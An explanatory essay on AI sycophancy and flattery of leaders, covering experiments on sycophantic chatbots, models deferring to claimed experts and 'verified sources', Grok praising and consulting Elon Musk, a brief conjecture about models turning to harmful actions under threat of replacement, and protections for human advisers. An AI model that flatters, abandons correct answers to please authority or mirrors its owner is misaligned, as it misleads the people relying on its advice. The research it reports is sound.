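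To see how such replies affect people, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the non-sycophantic version, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The imagined quarrels produced larger effects. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither a friendlier style nor being told that a human had written the reply changed how right they felt.

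The researchers measured these effects by comparing the sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so the study compared a typical product with a stern critic. Part of the difference could come from the critic persuading people that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also chose ambiguous quarrels for the live experiment, so some participants who became more convinced that they were right may have been correct.

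### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison with people who had no AI. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. These included dividing money between savings and shares, forecasting a company's earnings, and choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger. Most of the choices involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or spent about three minutes talking with a chatbot, and their first message to it stated that leaning.

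The chatbot was sycophantic by the study's main measure: 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. It also agreed more than it disagreed, and flattered more than it criticised, in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without AI, the final choices of people who leaned toward a higher number were about 1.03 standard deviations above those of people who leaned toward a lower one (a standard deviation measures how widely choices normally spread). Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

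Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the two groups further apart.

Moving toward the middle doesn't always improve a decision, since a person's first leaning may be right. But in the tasks with a correct answer, errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Some of the narrowing may be an artefact of the three yes-or-no choices, because people already at one end can move only toward the other. When the researchers replaced those choices with participants' certainty, the effect fell to 0.13 but was still clearly different from zero.

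A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of its points supported that leaning. With this version, the gap between the two groups was about the same as without AI. It also did less than the ordinary chatbot to reduce errors, though the difference wasn't always statistically reliable, and it made people more certain of their choices. The share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst.

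### How both results can hold

Even when an adviser favours someone's opinion, most of the reasons that are new to that person can count against it, because people tend to have already thought of the reasons for what they want to do. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this explanation. As an invented example, suppose a choice has five reasons for it and five against, all equally good. Someone who leans toward the choice has thought of four reasons for it and one against, a lead of three. A chatbot then raises five reasons, picked at random within each side.

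| Reasons the chatbot raises | New ones for | New ones against | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 2 against | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 4 for, 1 against | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 5 for, 0 against | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The first row resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, and the second their more flattering one. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot was closer to the third. It was told to treat the user's conduct as justified, and fewer than 10% of its replies raised the other person's point of view, which someone in a quarrel is likely to have missed. The number puzzle in Batista and Griffiths's study was also near this extreme, because its examples all fitted the player's guess.

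A chatbot that knows how share prices usually behave can improve a user's forecast, but when asked about a quarrel, it has only the user's account. Being wrong about a forecast also hurts less than being wrong about how one treated a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may have stronger effects when people's identity or self-regard is at stake.

Even the results on what people like are compatible. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery to condemnation, while participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra flattery less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary amount, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People may want about as much validation as current products give them.

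A leader's favourite policy resembles the 30 decisions in involving facts that a model may know, and the quarrels in involving the leader's pride. If courtiers have already supplied all five reasons for a plan and none against, even a chatbot that leans toward the leader would tell the leader something new each time it mentioned a drawback. By the arithmetic above, a flattered leader would gain more from a mildly sycophantic model than an ordinary user does. This assumes that the leader takes those drawbacks into account, which the experiments on power and advice give reason to doubt.

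Neither experiment can settle this. The participants were members of the public deciding about small sums or their own relationships. They had no authority over anyone, no public commitment to defend and no staff who would later act on the answer. Their conversations lasted only three minutes or eight rounds, so the results may not hold for daily use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Compared with the neutral group, those with the sycophantic AI shifted toward taking problems to AI instead of to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood explained more of this shift than any other factor, and greater certainty didn't explain it. If leaders react similarly, a flattering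 model could do harm by displacing the people who would have objected, regardless of the quality of its own advice.

### Who measures the models

Developers publish their own sycophancy scores, usually in documents that accompany a new model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI wrote the prompts, ran the test and had an obvious interest in the result after the events of April.

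In Cheng and colleagues' counts, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 depends on the test. Among replies to personal questions that took a clear side, GPT-4o affirmed the user 91.3% of the time and GPT-5 90.9%. On harmful or dishonest actions, the rate fell from 67% to 57%, but GPT-5 took a clear side in only 8% of those replies. These figures and OpenAI's can all be correct because they measure different behaviour.

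Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published figures from real use. According to Ye and colleagues, it found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where the user didn't push back and 18% of those where the user did. Here too the company was judging its own product, but it used real users' questions rather than ones it had written for the test. The doubling suggests that a test with a single question and answer will miss much of the sycophancy a leader encounters when arguing with a model.

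In the broadest outside comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. They had a language model count the arguments on each side, after checking its ratings against those of human assistants. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. There has been no clear trend since 2024, so on this measure there is little support for either the fear that models are becoming more sycophantic or the companies' claims of improvement.

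None of these figures is a sycophancy score for the flagship models on sale in late 2026. Isley and colleagues did use recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash), but they kept only the replies that told users they were wrong, so their results concern tone, not how often the models gave in. Ye and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that someone independent still needed to establish whether sycophancy had decreased and, if so, which kind.

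How a model ranks can depend on which kind of sycophancy is tested. Ye and colleagues point to two widely used tests, one of which ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers and the other as the least. The first checks whether a model abandons a fact when the user disputes it, and the second checks whether it validates the user and accepts their framing when they ask for advice. The first test would be more useful to a minister choosing a model to check the figures in a budget, and the second to one who wants to ask whether the budget is wise.

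## Whether AI models defer to rank and to their owners

Language models may flatter people regardless of rank, whereas a courtier has more reason to flatter a king than a gardener. Most tests of AI sycophancy don't specify the asker's rank, so a model could do badly on them and still treat a minister and a schoolchild alike. Du and colleagues point out that an adviser and a politician both know which of them has authority over the other, while status is usually undefined in a conversation with an AI model.

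A leader can reveal their rank to an AI model by giving a name or a title. Researchers know little about how the model then responds, because they have mostly varied the expertise of the person said to hold an opinion, not that person's rank, and the results of those studies seem to conflict.

### The professor and the physician

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and put a user's wrong answer in front of each question. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of this was chance, since a model guessing among four options would pick the user's answer a quarter of the time. In some versions, the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, which changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage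 points. The models' patterns of internal activity for beginners and experts largely overlapped, which suggests that the models barely encoded the claim.

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found nearly the opposite. They took medical licensing questions that three small models could answer correctly and added a hint that someone favoured a particular wrong answer. The hint had almost no effect when that person was a first-year medical student, but the models' accuracy on these questions fell to 15%, 29% and 34% when it was a board-certified physician.

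Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both experiments, so the results probably differ because of how the researchers asked. The table shows the wording of the strongest claims and of two claims from a later experiment.

| Experiment | Wording | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "I am a professor in computer science, and I believe..." | General knowledge |
| Joswin and colleagues | "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B" | Medicine |
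| Kumar and Chopra, user | "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]" | Trivia |
| Kumar and Chopra, source | "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" | Trivia |

The field of the question probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models with wording like the physician's and found that expertise generally mattered in mathematics and law too. The mathematics results are weaker evidence because the models got only 18% to 36% of those questions right without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

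The remaining differences are the grammar and position of the claim. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, in the user's voice, while Joswin and colleagues put it after the question and attributed it to someone else. Third-person wording does not by itself make an opinion more persuasive, since Wang and colleagues found that "they believe" moved models less than "I believe". But a credential may influence a model more when the prompt states it as a fact about a third party than when a user claims it, since anyone can type that they are a professor. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by changing one feature at a time.

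In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were influenced more by a "verified source" or by a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of the models, a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned between 45% and 88% of the trivia answers that the model had originally got right. The user's claim had less influence on most of them. GPT-OSS, for example, favoured the wrong answer 75% of the time after the note and 25% of the time after the user's claim. The two had similar effects on OLMo-2, and neither swayed Gemini.

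Kumar and Chopra also found evidence that models process the two kinds of endorsement differently. They identified the pattern of internal activity that accompanied each kind and subtracted it. In the model Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with the source by 70 points but agreement with the user by only 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. A developer could therefore train a model not to defer to its users and leave it almost as willing to believe claims marked as verified in a document.

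### When following an expert is right

Some of this deference is sensible. In Mammen and colleagues' experiment, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly by itself. A physician's correct hint raised this to 92.4%, and a wrong hint lowered it to 18.7%. If the physician is right with probability p, the model's accuracy is

0.924p + 0.187(1 − p),

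which is better than 54.3% whenever p is above 0.48. The model therefore gains by listening to any physician who is right about half the time, and most physicians presumably do better than that on medical questions.

But if the physician is right 90% of the time, the model is right only 85% of the time, so the physician would have done better not to consult it. Deference makes the model's answers more accurate but makes it less useful as a second opinion.

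Suppose a physician thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right and tells the model that she favours it. The model will agree 92.4% of the time if she is right and up to 81.3% of the time if she is wrong (the upper limit assumes that all its errors follow her hint). The likelihood ratio of its agreement could therefore be as low as 1.1, which would raise her confidence only to 53%. If she had kept her opinion to herself, the model would have picked the right answer 54.3% of the time and any particular wrong one about 15% of the time, assuming its errors were spread evenly over three options. If it then picked her answer, the likelihood ratio would be 3.6 and her confidence would rise to 78%.

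A leader who mostly wants a correct answer may be happy for a model to follow good experts, but one who wants to know whether the experts are right needs the model to judge the question independently.

Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that information about a source is real evidence when nobody can check the claim directly. An admission can count for more when it is hard for the speaker to make, as when a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax. The strength of an argument that is all on the page is a separate question, and models seem to confuse the two. Loi reports that GPT-6 Sol scored an argument based on national security 0.36 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it attributed the same text to College Republicans. An argument about civil rights scored 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two attributions. The gap depended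 on the content as well as the source, so a general bias toward one group can't explain it. The model may have marked the national security argument down because CODEPINK seemed unlikely to make it.

Unwarranted deference is hard to remove without losing the useful kind. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were only 27% for Opus 5 but 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 rejected some suggestions it should have accepted. Instructing a model to resist users also made it less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

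### What a briefing can do to a leader's opinion

These experiments suggest that a leader's view could influence a model more when it appears in a staff briefing than when the leader types it. This is an inference, since none of the experiments used a leader's views or a real briefing.

A minister might believe that sanctions will bring a neighbouring government to terms within a year. She could tell a model this herself, or a junior official could ask the model and mention that the minister thinks so. Her staff could also write a paper stating that "the ministry's assessment is that sanctions will succeed within a year" and give it to the model. The evidence for the claim is the same in all three cases, but the paper presents her hunch as the ministry's finding.

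Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and most often when it came from a source that looked credible. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. For most models, a user's claim that a lookup tool had returned an answer was nearly as persuasive as the same answer from the tool itself. If the same holds for briefings, the official's remark would sway the model less than the ministry's paper.

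The minister might then hear that an AI analysis had confirmed her ministry's assessment. She would have no obvious way to know that she had supplied the assessment herself, and training a model to resist users might not protect her much. Staff could avoid some of this by labelling her opinion as an opinion and giving the model the reports on sanctions without the conclusion.

### Office and the power to punish

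No published experiment appears to vary only the asker's political office, or only the asker's power to punish the model, and measure whether the model's advice changes, though several come close.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), six models acted out conversations between people of unequal rank, such as a manager and an employee or a judge and a lawyer. One character tried to persuade the other. With all six models, higher-ranking persuaders succeeded more often than lower-ranking ones, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. With GPT-5, superiors succeeded 18.2% of the time and subordinates 15.7%.

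The gap is small, and it may not show that rank is persuasive. When the researchers made the employee the persuader, they also made the manager the listener, so perhaps the models wrote managers as harder to convince. A model playing an employee may also imitate how employees behave in books and films, which is different from deferring to the person the model itself is working for.

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of a small OpenAI model rate the sentiment of film reviews, then let each see the other's ratings and change its own. Barkett labelled one copy a "junior trainee" and the other a "senior expert and team leader". The junior copy moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior copy did so in 24%. In a further test with two different models, the weaker one gave way about three quarters of the time whatever its label. Since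 "senior expert and team leader" describes both expertise and rank, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Still, an office that sets up its AI system as a junior aide may get more agreement than it wants.

The effect of a job title is also hard to study because the title can contain relevant information. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who mentions being a vice-president at a consulting firm reveals both high status and interests that could reasonably shape the answer. It recommends keeping the wording of the request identical and changing only the cue about the user. In the paper's case study, three models gave systematically different answers to people with different Chilean names, most consistently on questions about employment. But names can suggest class, sex and ethnicity, and a different answer is not necessarily more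 flattering.

A researcher could test whether a model defers to office by attributing the same opinion about a budget to a serving finance minister and to a retired one, who knows about as much but no longer has power. To test whether the model defers to avoid punishment, the prompt could say that the asker decides whether to replace it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) suggests that models agree with people under normal conditions but may turn to harmful actions when they face an existential threat. If so, threatening a model might make it less obedient, although threats make most courtiers more obedient. This remains a conjecture, and acting against a leader is different from giving frank advice.

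A famous leader may get more agreement because their views are public, rather than because they are powerful. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no significant link between users' demographic traits and sycophancy, but information about the user, such as a stored profile, tended to increase agreement. Models also took on a user's political perspective more often, but only when they could infer it accurately. A model might need many conversations to infer a private citizen's politics, whereas a president's speeches are probably in its training data. If the model can identify the president, it may be able to infer their opinion without being told, so it would be too late for the president to follow Han Fei's advice and hide their wishes.

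### Grok and Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Musk extravagantly on X, the social network he owns. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that Grok called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and said he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Many of the posts then disappeared. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) reported that he won every comparison, but AllMind, a summary of news coverage, lists exceptions, including the baseball player Shohei Ohtani.

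Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. Adversarial prompting means wording a request to push a model into answers its developer did not intend. Some users were trying to provoke Grok with ridiculous contests. But The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* noted that many of the questions were open-ended, and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked to. VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API overshadowed* pointed out that Musk had not addressed whether training had biased the model in his favour.

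An earlier episode offers a possible explanation. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted xAI's account of the cause: when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was xAI's product, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said and tried to align itself with them. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, in The Decoder, reported that Grok did this with contentious questions but not when asked for the best type of mango. Its system prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides but none to consult Musk.

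So a model can defer to its owner without orders, fear or hope of reward, if it can identify its owner and treats the owner's opinions as its own. xAI responded by telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. According to AllMind, xAI wrote in Grok's published instructions in November that mirroring Musk was "not the desired policy" and that a fix to the underlying model was coming. If that is accurate, xAI knew by then that instructions alone had not solved the problem.

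Grok had also become more agreeable in general. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that sycophancy, as measured in xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025), had risen sharply since Grok 4. This could explain why Grok agreed with users who wanted to hear that Musk would beat a boxer. It would not explain why an open-ended question led to Musk rather than another celebrity. Asking Grok the same questions about other famous people, and asking other companies' chatbots about Musk, would help separate these causes.

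Grok was flattering Musk in front of other people, and the reports don't show what it tells him when he asks for advice. The praise may have been unwelcome, since it embarrassed him and he disowned it. A human flatterer would probably have noticed that it was making him look ridiculous.

### Models and their makers

Companies have a commercial interest in models that speak well of them. DarkBench, a set of tests that Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, includes questions that ask a chatbot to compare its developer's products with those of competitors. Some models favoured their developers' products. This bias would matter to a government that asked a model which AI system to buy. The results are weaker evidence of whether a model would tell its developer's chief executive that a strategy was failing, which would need a separate test.

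Developers also ask models about the principles used to train them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document setting out such principles, a constitution for its Claude models. The company writes there that training on the document has shaped Claude's endorsement of it, so the company does not take that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Anthropic also wants to know where Claude disagrees.

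Anthropic would learn more from its model's objection than from its endorsement, as with a human flatterer, though training might suppress objections altogether. The same applies to any leader who has a model trained on the party's manifesto or the company's strategy and then asks the model to assess it.

### Ministries and armies

Several governments are exploring language models for military decisions, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). The models could summarise intelligence as it comes in, recommend courses of action and advise commanders. The paper lists American projects, including one from November 2024 that put a version of Claude in a cloud for classified work.

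Jonathan Kwik, a specialist in the law of military technology, argued in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) that sycophancy is a weakness in military AI systems. In the short term it can reinforce commanders' existing biases, and over time it can lead organisations to trust the system too much. In July 2026 the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, also warned about AI that flatters.

Authority is a particular problem for military planning systems, which have to obey a commander's orders but question the commander's factual claims. If an order says that a brigade must take a lightly defended bridge by Friday, the system should accept the goal and the deadline but question whether the bridge is lightly defended, because the commander's rank does not make that more likely to be true. Both the order and the claim reach the model in one official document, and the experiments with "verified"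 sources suggest that it may accept the claim as readily as the order. Military staff could reduce this risk by listing factual assumptions separately and having the model check them against the original intelligence before it sees the plan.

Warnings about these systems don't show that flattery from an AI model has already shaped a war or a law. To show that, an investigator would need the prompts and answers, some indication that the model would have answered differently if it hadn't known what the official wanted, and evidence that the answer affected the decision. The last is needed because a leader who already favoured a policy might have gone ahead without the flattering answer.

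## Protected advisers and independent sources

A leader can get better advice by giving up some power over each adviser, or by hearing several advisers who are unlikely to share the same fears and errors. Rulers have tried both for centuries, but few people have measured the results.

Protection has to be strong to change what an adviser does. The engineer in the earlier example expected to lose $10,000 and gain only $1,000 by warning her company about a launch. If a rule prevented half of all retaliation, she would still expect a net loss of $4,000. The rule would have to prevent more than 90% of retaliation for her to expect a net gain from speaking up.

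| Adviser | Protection | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavelli's chosen few | The ruler's promise | The ruler |
| Remonstrating officials in imperial China | Custom and the duties of the office | The emperor |
| Head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics | A four-year term | The president, who may end the term early |
| US inspectors general | Notice to Congress, with reasons | The president, after 30 days' notice |
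| Users of the State Department's Dissent Channel | Department rules against reprisal | The department's leadership |

### Permission from the ruler

Machiavelli answered his own dilemma by advising the ruler to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. The ruler should question them about everything, favour those who speak most openly, and then decide alone. This protects his standing, because the public never sees anyone contradict him. But he can't ask about a problem that nobody has mentioned to him, and he may choose people who already agree with him. Machiavelli named no ruler who had succeeded by following this advice.

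Several Chinese dynasties employed remonstrating officials, whose duty was to tell the emperor when he was wrong. The most famous was Wei Zheng, who had served a brother and rival of the Tang emperor Taizong. Taizong killed the brother, took the throne in 626 and employed Wei, who criticised him for the next 17 years. After Wei died, Taizong began to doubt his loyalty and had Wei's memorial stone pulled down. He restored it after a failed campaign in Korea, saying that Wei would have stopped him from going. Scholar-officials wrote these histories, and they had an interest in showing that good emperors listened to their officials.

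Wei's safety depended on Taizong's temperament. In 1524 the Jiajing emperor of the Ming dynasty had more than a hundred officials beaten for protesting about honours he wanted for his late father, and at least sixteen died. Some officials kept criticising him, many out of conscience. But a beating could also earn an official a good reputation among scholars, which gave him a reason to object whether or not the emperor was wrong.

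### The dismissals of 2025

Modern governments write the protection into law. An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside one US agency and reports to its head and to Congress, so Congress doesn't have to rely on the agency head for bad news. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Donald Trump fired 17 inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a two-sentence email gave "changing priorities" as the reason. The White House also called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", as reported in Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025).

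Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, which required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. She still refused to reinstate them, because he could give the notice and lawfully remove them a month later. By July 2026 the two sides were preparing to ask for a final ruling on the remaining claims, which included back pay. The law therefore made dismissal slower and more public when a president obeyed it, but it did not prevent a president from removing an inspector general.

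The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the monthly US jobs figures, has a fixed term of four years "unless sooner removed", according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025*. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported just over 70,000 new jobs for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000. Within hours, Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed she had faked the numbers. CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* found no evidence for this and noted that the bureau often revises its figures as more survey responses arrive.

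Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the president wanted "his own people there" to make the numbers more transparent and reliable, and that a commissioner ought to explain revisions of that size, according to The Hill's *White House officials defend Trump’s firing of BLS chief*. Former commissioners and economists from both left and right disputed the accusation, NDTV Profit's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto To Head Agency* reported. Critics feared the dismissal would make people trust the figures less.

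The next jobs report, under a career official, was even worse for the president, showing only 22,000 new jobs, according to The Space Coast Rocket's *Trump Fired BLS Chief Over ‘Rigged’ Jobs Report* (2025). The White House withdrew its first nominee, an economist from a conservative think tank, and in August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015. The commissioner is the only political appointee among about 2,000 staff, so a frightened commissioner would struggle to change a number without many people noticing, a safeguard that is missing when an adviser writes a memo alone.

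Senior intelligence officials had less legal protection than either group. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, Mike Collins, and his deputy. The council had recently judged that Venezuela's government probably did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted Trump's stated grounds for deporting alleged members. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's early assessment had found that American air strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months, while Trump said they had obliterated it. Officials cited a loss of confidence in Kruse. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the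 administration was treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

The evidence that the administration punished unwelcome news is stronger in some of these cases than in others. McEntarfer's case is the clearest, because Trump cited her numbers as his reason for firing her. The timing suggests the same about Collins and Kruse, but the stated reasons were different. The inspectors general were fired all at once, and nobody cited a particular report as the reason.

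Colleagues who see someone dismissed after delivering bad news may conclude that the leader punishes it, whatever the real reason was. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a leader punishes bad news. A punitive leader would dismiss four out of five people who bring it, and a tolerant one would dismiss one in ten for unrelated reasons. After a single dismissal, the official should raise that estimate to 77%. A leader with a good reason to remove someone who has just delivered bad news should therefore explain it in detail, as the law on inspectors general requires.

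### What the courts will still protect

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Dozens of similar agencies probably lost their protection too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should qualify.

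Chief Justice Roberts argued that subordinates must be removable to "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted by Texas Standard. This is a serious objection to protecting advisers, since an adviser nobody can dismiss may be lazy or hostile for years. The objection is weaker for people who only advise, because the leader can ignore them. The ruling concerned an agency that regulates private parties, and the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so Congress may have more room to protect advisers.

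The legal protection of lower-ranking officials and career staff is still in dispute. By law, the government can remove most of them only for reasons that promote "the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to reply (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals decided that no such restriction could bind the president (CBS News, *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*). In October Judge Furman rejected that argument in the case of Maurene Comey, a fired prosecutor (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). An appeals court was due to consider the same question with all its judges sitting, and the Supreme Court will probably have the last word. Until then, an analyst deciding whether to write an unwelcome report can't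 know how much protection the law provides.

### A channel for dissent

The State Department protects dissenting messages rather than advisers' jobs. In 1970 about 250 of its employees signed a statement against the American attack on Cambodia, and President Nixon wanted to fire them. The department resisted, and by 1972 it had created the Dissent Channel, through which staff can send confidential objections to senior officials, who must respond.

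State Department staff rarely use the Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. They regard the channel as a last resort for when ordinary argument has failed. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) suggested that dissent also declines when diplomats feel insecure in their careers, so leaders would receive the fewest messages when they most need them.

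Evidence that the State Department's Dissent Channel affects policy is mostly anecdotal. In April 1971, American diplomats in Dhaka used the new right to dissent to protest against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh, but Nixon did not change his policy. Berndt and Holzer say that later messages have prompted reviews and altered the timing of policies, but both worked for the department and Holzer had overseen the channel. Most of the messages they rely on are classified.

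The rules against reprisal have sometimes failed. In 1994 four diplomats in Dublin objected to their ambassador's support for giving the Irish republican leader Gerry Adams a US visa. Two of them then received damaging appraisals. An older version of the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* made ambassadors responsible for protecting people who used the department's Dissent Channel, but the department's inspector general found that the ambassador had retaliated. A later inspector general of the department was among those Trump fired in 2025.

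Better evidence for protected advice comes from budget forecasts. In *Over-optimism in forecasts by official budget agencies and its implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts in 33 countries. Governments tended to expect more growth and healthier budgets than they got, especially during booms and when forecasting further ahead. Chile avoided this bias. Panels of independent experts forecast its long-run growth and copper prices, and a budget rule required the government to use their forecasts. One country's experience can't prove that protected advice works, but the rule addresses a weakness of the Dissent Channel, whose readers can reply to a message without changing the policy.

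### Experts who want something

A leader who can't make an adviser neutral may benefit from hearing another who wants something different. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies a leader who hears in turn from two experts. Both know the facts perfectly, but each would like a different decision from the one the leader would make. In their model, consulting both never helps if they lean the same way, as two generals who want a larger army do. It always helps if they lean in opposite directions, as a general and a treasury official might, because each has reason to correct the other's exaggerations. These opposed experts may reveal everything they know if they also have a chance to reply.

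The result suggests that a large cabinet can be useless if its ministers all want to please the same president. They are biased in the same direction, so adding another minister changes little. The model also assumes that the leader knows the direction of each expert's bias, which a good flatterer hides.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason for using opponents in *Advocates* (1999). They asked who will look for evidence when the leader can reward advisers only according to the decision. Suppose an investigator can search for evidence in favour of a change and in favour of its opposite. Each search costs $1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one search succeeds, the leader acts on that evidence and pays a bonus. If both succeed or both fail, the leader does nothing and pays no bonus.

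A single investigator who has made the first search has little reason to make the second. It wins the bonus if the first search failed, but loses it if the first one succeeded:

0.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08.

The bonus must therefore be at least $12,500 to make the second search worth $1,000. With a separate advocate for each side, each one wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $4,170 is enough. On average the leader pays $6,000 for the single investigator and $2,000 for the two advocates together. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a neutral investigator needs a larger bonus than an advocate, whose findings can undo an opponent's success but not their own.

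Competition can also produce bad advice. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, studied two advisers who want only to be the one the client follows. In each round both see the same evidence about whether a lottery will come up black or white. They state a probability, the client bets on the preferred adviser's advice, and everyone sees the result. If c is the probability an adviser gave to the colour that won, the client updates the first adviser's weight from w₁ to

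w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²).

Suppose a favoured adviser has a weight of 0.8, an ignored one has 0.2, and both see a 40% chance of black. If both report it honestly, their weights stay the same. If the ignored adviser instead claims to be certain of black, and black wins, that adviser's weight rises to 0.61. The lie has a 40% chance of working, and an ignored adviser has little to lose if it fails. The favoured adviser does best by staying moderate and close to the truth.

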